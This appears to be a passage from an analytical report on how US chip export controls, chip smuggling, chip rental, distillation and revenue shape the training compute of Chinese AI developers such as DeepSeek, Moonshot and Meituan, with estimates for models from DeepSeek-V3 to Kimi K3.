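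The Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. It says Chinese companies probably rent chips in the United States too, but prefer other countries because the US government can collect intelligence more easily there. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use chips abroad for large training runs, because sending data over long distances causes delays. This seems mistaken, because most of the data in training moves between chips in the same building, and the developer in China mainly sends instructions and receives results.

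### The first weeks of the new rule

Because of the November rule's license requirements, Dell and Super Micro have reportedly told customers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand that they cannot ship servers already on order, according to Nanos and colleagues. Data center operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips.

The rule has also disrupted smuggling. *Chinese smugglers turn to Europe as Nvidia ends shipments to Southeast Asia* (Morales, 2026) reports that smugglers are looking for chips in Europe instead, and that a shortage in China threatens to slow AI development there.

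These early effects fall mostly on new supply, because data centers with existing Chinese tenants do not need licenses until February. Those tenants may be renting almost as much as before. The rule also does not stop Chinese companies from using chips in the United States. Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company can legally build a data center there and use it from abroad.

### China's total with smuggled and rented chips

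According to Epoch AI's ownership data, Chinese companies own just over 5% of the 17.1 million H100e sold worldwide by the end of 2025, or about 0.9 million. Counting smuggled chips as China's would raise its share but not the world total, which already includes them.

| | China's total (H100e) | Share of the world total |
|---|---|---|
| Known to be Chinese-owned | 0.9 million | 5% |
| With the low smuggling estimate | 1.2 million | 7% |
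| With the median estimate | 1.6 million | 9% |
| With the high estimate | 2.5 million | 15% |
| With the median estimate and rented chips | 2.6 million | 15% |

Epoch AI's broader count, which appears to include more Chinese chip designers, is 1.2 million H100e. Adding the median smuggling estimate to that count instead gives a total of about 1.9 million and a share of 11%.

The last row of the table mixes dates, because the rental figure is from spring 2026. ChinaTalk's own total avoids most of this problem. It includes 460,000 H100e of legally imported chips, 452,000 smuggled, 904,000 made in China and 1.03 million rented. Together these come to 2.8 million, or 14% of the 20 million worldwide. By this count, smuggled and rented chips make up just over half of the computing power available to Chinese companies.

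In the second part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Nick Corvino reached almost the same total by estimating how much computing power China's AI companies need. The agreement is encouraging but could be partly luck, since Corvino considers this method less precise than counting chips.

Without smuggled or rented chips, Chinese companies have about one-fourteenth as much computing power as the five largest American owners. Smuggled chips raise this to an eighth, and rented ones raise it further, to just over a fifth. At the growth rates used earlier, a developer with a fifth of the leader's computing power and equally good methods would be seven or eight months behind, near the upper end of the lag in model quality measured in spring and summer 2026. Smuggled and rented chips could therefore explain much of what critics of the controls attribute to Chinese efficiency.

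### Whether leakage means failure

Smuggling has been larger than some supporters of the controls expected. Amodei thought a country could hide $1 billion of chip purchases but would struggle to hide $10 billion. At the prices in Epoch AI's cases, 660,000 H100e would cost about $12 billion to $16 billion before any markup. Investigators uncovered some of the largest alleged schemes only after many of the chips had gone.

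Still, the price of smuggled chips suggests that the controls have some effect. Epoch AI reports that these chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. Chinese buyers would not pay that if they could easily get the same chips legally. At those prices, a company with a fixed budget gets fewer chips, and it cannot count on Nvidia to repair them.

The volume is also small compared with what China might have bought. Huang put the Chinese market at $50 billion a year in 2025. At $18,000 to $25,000 per H100e, that would buy 2 to 2.8 million H100e a year, so the 480,000 smuggled in 2025 would be between a sixth and a quarter of the total. Huang had an interest in overstating the market, but smuggling would still fall short if the market were half that size. Smuggling would have replaced most of the lost sales only if the amount smuggled was near the top of Epoch AI's range.

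Rental is a more serious failure, because it let leading Chinese developers legally use large clusters of the best chips. The controls were supposed to make training advanced models harder, but for several years they left open the easiest way to do it. This was a gap in the rules and doesn't show that the government cannot enforce them. If BIS enforces the November rule, the amount of computing power that Chinese companies rent should fall sharply after February 2027. If it doesn't, or if smuggling through Europe makes up the difference, critics will have much stronger evidence that chip controls cannot work.

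## How the controls have affected the training of Chinese models

Chinese developers train their best models with far less compute than American developers do. Kimi K3, the strongest Chinese model of mid-2026, took about a twentieth as much compute as the largest known American training run. Export controls are one cause. Chinese developers also have less revenue and capital, some chose to stay small, and the Chinese government has kept out chips that the United States would have let them buy.

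### Training compute in the two countries

DeepSeek disclosed enough for a 2024 baseline in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). V3 has 671 billion parameters, uses 37 billion of them for each token, and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The standard formula gives

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

DeepSeek trained V3 with a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, a level that GPT-4 had passed 21 months earlier. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, which builds on V3, at 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and guesses that OpenAI's reasoning model o1 took ten times as much.

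The same formula works for later Chinese models. The figures for Kimi K2 come from Moonshot's *Kimi K2* (2025), those for V4 Pro from DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), and those for Kimi K3 and Meituan's LongCat 2.0 from Cunningham.

| Model | Release | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
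| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
| LongCat 2.0 | June 2026 | about 48 billion | over 35 trillion | 1.0 × 10²⁵ |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 104 billion | 35 trillion (assumed) | 2.2 × 10²⁵ |
| Grok 4 (United States) | July 2025 | | | 5 × 10²⁶ |

K3's total is the least certain of the Chinese figures. Nvidia lists the size of K3's training data as undisclosed, so Cunningham uses LongCat's figure of 35 trillion tokens and estimates 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, slightly more than the formula gives. All the Chinese totals are somewhat low because the formula leaves out later training.

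Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, with 21 to 23 times the compute of K3 and about 50 times that of V4 Pro. Larger American runs may well exist, since several leading companies no longer disclose the figures needed to estimate their compute, and Epoch AI finds that frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. China's largest run may also be missing from the table, since Epoch AI suspects that ByteDance's Doubao Pro, like Grok 4, used a lot of compute relative to its ability.

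DeepSeek's training compute tripled in the 16 months between V3 and V4 Pro, whereas the trend of fivefold growth a year would have multiplied it by more than eight. Moonshot's grew about sevenfold in a year, if the assumption about K3's data is right. Both companies faced the same US export controls, so something else must explain much of the difference in their growth.

V3 is also weaker evidence of a chip shortage than people often assume. DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 H800s in under two months. If the company had about 50,000 Hopper chips around that time, as Amodei wrote, the final run used only about 4% of them. DeepSeek needed others for experiments and serving users, but it could probably have trained a larger model. The reported cost of $5.6 million assumes a rental price of $2 per chip-hour and excludes earlier research.

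### Which chips trained which models

Reports that a company "trained" a model on Huawei chips can refer to very different amounts of work. Pre-training, the first and usually most expensive stage, runs trillions of tokens through the model. Post-training then improves the model's behavior and skill at particular tasks. Much of post-training is inference, which suits Huawei's chips better than pre-training does.

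| Model | Pre-training | Post-training | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R2 (planned) | Ascend attempt failed, then Nvidia | Unclear | Ascend |
| DeepSeek V4 | Probably Nvidia | Possibly Ascend in part | Ascend, at least in part |
| Kimi K3 | Nvidia | Not disclosed | Nvidia H20 |
| LongCat 2.0 | Chinese chips | Chinese chips | Not disclosed |

**DeepSeek R2.** In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that Chinese officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train R2, the planned successor to R1, on Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek could not complete a successful training run. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept the Ascends for inference, and the model missed its planned release date. US export controls contributed to this delay only indirectly. DeepSeek had Nvidia chips it could have used from the start, but Chinese officials wanted it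 to try Ascends.

**DeepSeek V4.** DeepSeek optimized V4 for Huawei's Ascend chips, and Reuters reported that the company had used some of them in training. Huawei did not specify which stage of training. DeepSeek wrote in its technical report that it had tested a method for running mixtures of experts on both Nvidia and Ascend chips, and that the method sped up ordinary inference by 1.5 to 1.73 times. This shows that V4's software can run on Ascend chips, but not which chips DeepSeek used for pre-training.

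In December 2025 The Information reported that DeepSeek was using smuggled Blackwell chips to develop an upcoming model, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025). Smugglers had allegedly installed the chips in data centers abroad, waited for inspectors to approve them, then dismantled the servers and shipped them to China. Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that it had seen no evidence of such "phantom datacenters" and that the story seemed far-fetched, but said it pursued every tip.

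The best indication of how Huawei's chips were being used comes from DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. In July 2026, during the company's first fundraising from institutional investors, he answered questions for about four hours in a private meeting, and a transcript then spread online. DeepSeek has not published the transcript, but Bloomberg reported that the company paused its next funding round and that Liang was frustrated by the leak, which suggests the transcript is at least partly genuine.

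According to the transcript, DeepSeek had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei accelerators, which Liang considered equal to 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Cunningham finds that ratio reasonable for inference but far too generous to Huawei for training. He estimates that this many accelerators, running mostly V4 Flash, the smaller version of V4, could process 11 to 17 trillion tokens a day. That would cover DeepSeek's paid traffic of perhaps 3 to 10 trillion.

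The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*, which cites two people rather than the transcript, reports that Liang expected Huawei to start delivering training chips no earlier than the fourth quarter of 2026. If DeepSeek was still waiting for those chips in July, it almost certainly did not pre-train V4 on them. Other developers have since post-trained models on Huawei hardware. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes adjusting all the parameters of the V4 models on a large Ascend system.

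**Kimi K3.** Accounts of K3's training differ on which Nvidia chips Moonshot used, but none mentions Chinese chips. The Next Web relays a Bloomberg report that Alibaba, an investor in Moonshot, supplied a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia chips. Bloomberg's sources said they were H200s, which Alibaba disputes, though it does not dispute the deal.

The Information reported that Moonshot used Blackwell chips at two Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*. Neither company had enough chips, so Moonshot had to work out how to connect eight-chip servers in different data centers. White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios said Moonshot had also bought servers with GB300s and used others in Thailand. These accounts could all be true, since a developer may use different clusters for experiments, pre-training and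 post-training.

The Alibaba cluster alone would have been large enough. At 40% utilization with 16-bit numbers, 20,000 H200s could do 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 32 days. A run the size of Grok 4's would take them two years. Moonshot could therefore train a model close to the American frontier on the chips it reportedly had, but could not match the largest American runs.

LongCat 2.0 is the strongest evidence that Chinese chips can be used for pre-training. Meituan, a company best known for food delivery, trained the 1.6-trillion-parameter model entirely on Chinese-made chips, according to Fortune (2026). The technology analyst Paul Triolo told the magazine that this would have been "inconceivable" when the controls began in October 2022.

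Meituan used more than 50,000 accelerators. It did not name them, but disclosed that each had less memory than an H800, which has 80 gigabytes. Cunningham concludes that they were probably Huawei's older Ascend 910B, with 64 gigabytes, or something similar. Assuming 30% utilization and some time lost to failures, the run would have taken about 1.7 million chip-days, or a little over a month. Meituan reports that it never had to restart training from an earlier version of the model.

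Pre-training DeepSeek-V3 took 2.66 million H800-hours, which means that each H800 performed about 340 TFLOP/s of useful work. Cunningham estimates that each of the older chips Meituan used to train LongCat performed about 70 TFLOP/s, so Meituan needed roughly five times as many chip-hours as DeepSeek for the same amount of training.

LongCat ranks near Google's small Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, well below the best Chinese models. Its training run shows that a Chinese company can pre-train a large model without Nvidia chips, but the companies competing for the lead still prefer them for pre-training. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 of Huawei's newer 950DTs would take about 49 days (range 33 to 146) to pre-train a model of K3's size. The same number of Nvidia GB300s could do it in about five days.

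### How developers save compute

Most of these models are mixtures of experts that use a small share of their parameters for each token. V3 used 5.5%, and V4 Pro uses 3%. K3 sends each token through 16 of its 896 experts. Cunningham calculates that training LongCat would have taken 33 times as much compute if it had used all 1.6 trillion of its parameters for every token.

Sparse models save arithmetic but not memory, because the chips still have to store the experts that a given token does not use. Meituan found that memory was its main bottleneck. Sparse models ease the shortage of computing power but increase demand for high-bandwidth memory, which is even scarcer in China.

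Developers also use shorter number formats. DeepSeek did much of V3's training arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, and was the first to show that this worked for a model of that size. For V4, DeepSeek stores most of the experts' parameters in 4 bits. To limit the loss of accuracy, it simulates the rounding during post-training, so the model learns to work with the rounded numbers. Moonshot does the same with K3. On current chips, the 4-bit format mainly saves memory. DeepSeek says its combination of 4-bit and 8-bit numbers runs no faster than 8-bit numbers alone, though future chips could make it a third more efficient.

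Attention is the part of a model that relates each token to earlier ones. In ordinary attention, doubling the length of a text quadruples the computation. V4 combines two forms that need less. The first merges the stored information for groups of neighboring tokens and uses only the groups most relevant to the current token. The second compresses the text much more heavily but uses all of it. With a million tokens of text, V4 Pro needs 27% as much computation per token as DeepSeek's previous model and 10% as much memory for the key-value cache.

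The Chinese training work most clearly traceable to US rules deals with slow links between chips. The H800 existed only because the 2022 rule limited link speed. DeepSeek arranged V3's training so that chips exchanged data while they were calculating, which hid nearly all of the delay, and it took this further with V4. It now calculates that one gigabyte per second of link speed is enough for every 6.1 TFLOP/s of arithmetic, and advises chipmakers that links faster than this would add little. The 2022 rule was meant to slow Chinese training, but it led DeepSeek to develop software that makes slow links matter less. DeepSeek has published some of that software for anyone to use.

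The other methods have less to do with the controls. Google researchers were building very large mixtures of experts before 2022, and American companies also want cheaper training and inference. Moonshot estimates on its product site, Kimi (2026), that K3's design and training methods turn compute into ability about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2's did a year earlier. RAND estimates that efficiency across the whole field improves about 2.8-fold a year. The two measures are not identical, but Moonshot's figure doesn't suggest that chip scarcity has made Chinese developers improve unusually fast.

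RAND argues that efficient methods also help developers with more chips, and DeepSeek and Moonshot publish their methods. Epoch AI doubts that Chinese developers invent better methods faster than American developers do, because testing a method takes compute and American companies pay researchers more.

### Training on American models' answers

Distillation helps trailing developers more than leading ones, because the developer of the best model has no stronger outside model to learn from. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on answers from its Claude models. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have collected 100 billion tokens this way. Pre-training uses trillions of tokens, but about 4 billion were enough to transfer much of the reasoning ability of DeepSeek's R1 to smaller models.

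In DeepSeek's experiments, distillation worked better for mathematics than for science. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, trained on R1's answers, scored 92.8% on a mathematics test, close to R1's 97.3%. On graduate-level science questions it scored only 49.1%, against 71.5% for R1. Epoch AI concludes that distillation could cut the compute needed for broad ability severalfold, but probably not tenfold. A developer also still has to train its model by trial and error, which takes compute and a large collection of practice tasks.

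DeepSeek rejected a similar accusation about R1, writing in Nature in September 2025 that it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs, although the web pages in its data contained some of them. After K3's release, a Chinese blogger argued that "this level of quality can't be achieved through distillation", according to Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*. Epoch AI's analysis partly supports the blogger, since distillation alone is unlikely to produce a model as broadly capable as K3, though it could still have saved Moonshot a lot of work.

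The accusations concern only the distillation of competitors' models. Chinese technical reports also use "distillation" for training a model on the outputs of the developer's own models, which nobody objects to. DeepSeek, for example, built V4 by training separate specialist models in fields such as mathematics and coding, then distilling them into one.

Companies would have a reason to distill competitors' models even if they had plenty of chips, because distillation is cheap, but a chip shortage makes it more valuable.

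### Experiments and users

A developer's final training run uses only a minority of its research compute, as Epoch AI found at OpenAI and at the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. Cunningham puts the share at one-fifth or less. If it was one-fifth for K3, the whole project would have occupied the 20,000-chip cluster for more than five months. A company short of chips can still complete one large run by giving it priority, but that leaves fewer chips for testing ideas for the next model.

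Meituan's researchers had to make this kind of choice in *LongCat Sparse Attention* (2026), which presents a form of attention that needs less compute. They compared it with two alternatives on a model with 69 billion parameters, but with only one on a model with 560 billion, citing "training resource constraints". Researchers everywhere skip some comparisons that need a lot of compute, so this is a small example of a limitation that outsiders mostly can't see.

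Users notice the shortage more directly. After K3's release, Moonshot ran out of capacity and put new subscribers on a waiting list. Lim (2026) writes in *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified* that in November 2026 DeepSeek began cutting off free users' long conversations and users reported daily limits.

Like Liang, other Chinese executives mostly blame chips. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said on November 18 that the new limits on remote access could slow development of a future version of its Hunyuan model. "It sets everyone back in China," he said (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026, *Jensen Huang is back, but China's AI chip crunch is far from over*). The next day Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company might scale back its long-term plans for data centers. These are predictions about a rule that had only just appeared, and neither man estimated the delay.

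Benjamin Ho, an analyst at Maybank, expects start-ups to suffer most because they will have to rent chips from larger competitors. Moonshot already depends on Alibaba, though Moonshot's K3 outperforms Alibaba's Qwen models. Ho says buyers such as DeepSeek wait more than a year for the newest Chinese chips, so the training chips that Liang expected by the end of 2026 could be late.

American developers are short of chips too, but they can buy or rent many more. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to rent xAI's entire Colossus 1 data center and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 has about 300,000 H100e, or 15 times as much as the cluster that Alibaba reportedly supplied to Moonshot. Before 2026, no Chinese company could legally have bought that many comparable Nvidia chips for use in China.

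### Revenue and capital

Even without export controls, most Chinese developers could not have afforded to match OpenAI's spending on computing. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. In late 2025, every Chinese company that mainly develops models was earning less than $1 billion a year, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025 and planned to spend $50 billion in 2026.

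Investors matter as much as revenue. As of December 2025, Anthropic expected to lose $5.2 billion for the year on revenue of $4.5 billion, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute that year as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. DeepSeek took no money from institutional investors until July 2026, which may help explain why its training runs grew more slowly than Moonshot's.

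At DeepSeek's price of $2 per GPU-hour and 40% utilization, a training run of 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP on H100s would cost roughly $31 million, and a run of Grok 4's size would cost roughly $700 million. A start-up earning less than $1 billion a year could afford the first but not the second, regardless of the export rules. Moonshot raised $3.5 billion in its latest funding round, so it could now pay for the larger run if it could get the chips. Its main constraint seems to have shifted from money to chips during 2026.

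The largest companies have placed $70 billion of orders for one Nvidia card, most of them unfilled, which suggests that money has not been their main constraint for some time.

A shortage of chips can also reduce revenue. Moonshot cannot collect subscriptions from people on a waiting list, and a company with less revenue attracts less capital to buy chips. The controls may therefore have caused part of the revenue gap. But Chinese companies also choose to give up revenue when they publish their models' weights. Other providers began to serve K3 as soon as Moonshot released it, and Moonshot does not necessarily earn anything from their customers.

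The Chinese government's decisions are another cause. Kok and colleagues cite a November 5 Reuters report that Beijing had withheld approval for about 600,000 H200s to enter from Hong Kong, which would be about 30 times as many chips as in the Alibaba cluster. The United States did not block these chips.

### What a fair comparison would need

To measure the effect of the controls, an analyst would have to compare China's actual training runs with those it would have carried out without them. Simply giving Chinese companies as many chips as American ones would exaggerate the effect. A fair estimate would need to settle several things:

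- How many chips each company could have paid for, given the revenue and investment it would have had with better access.
- How many Nvidia could have supplied during the chip shortage.
- Whether Beijing would have restricted imports anyway.
- How much compute Chinese developers really used, including rented chips and the restricted ones that Nanos and colleagues have traced to China.
- Which efficient methods they would have developed without a shortage, and how much they would have distilled from American models.

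No published study does all of this, but companies outside China offer a partial check. The French developer Mistral can buy any Nvidia chip, and its revenue in late 2025 was also below $1 billion a year. If Mistral's training runs turned out to be no larger than those of Chinese start-ups with similar funding, that would suggest that a lack of money, rather than export controls, limits the size of the start-ups' runs.

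The November 2026 rule offers a better test because it affects companies differently. Alibaba and ByteDance have relied on foreign data centers for their most advanced models, while Meituan has shown that it can train in China. If the rule has an effect, companies that depended on rented chips should slow down more than the others after February 2027. Researchers can also compare the outcome with a forecast the Institute for Progress made before the rule appeared. It projected that the computing power available to Chinese companies abroad would grow from about one million H100e at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later.

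American companies are also restricting distillation, according to The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips*. If all Chinese developers slow down in 2027, it will be hard to tell whether the chip controls or the distillation restrictions were responsible. A larger slowdown at the companies that rented the most chips would point to the controls.
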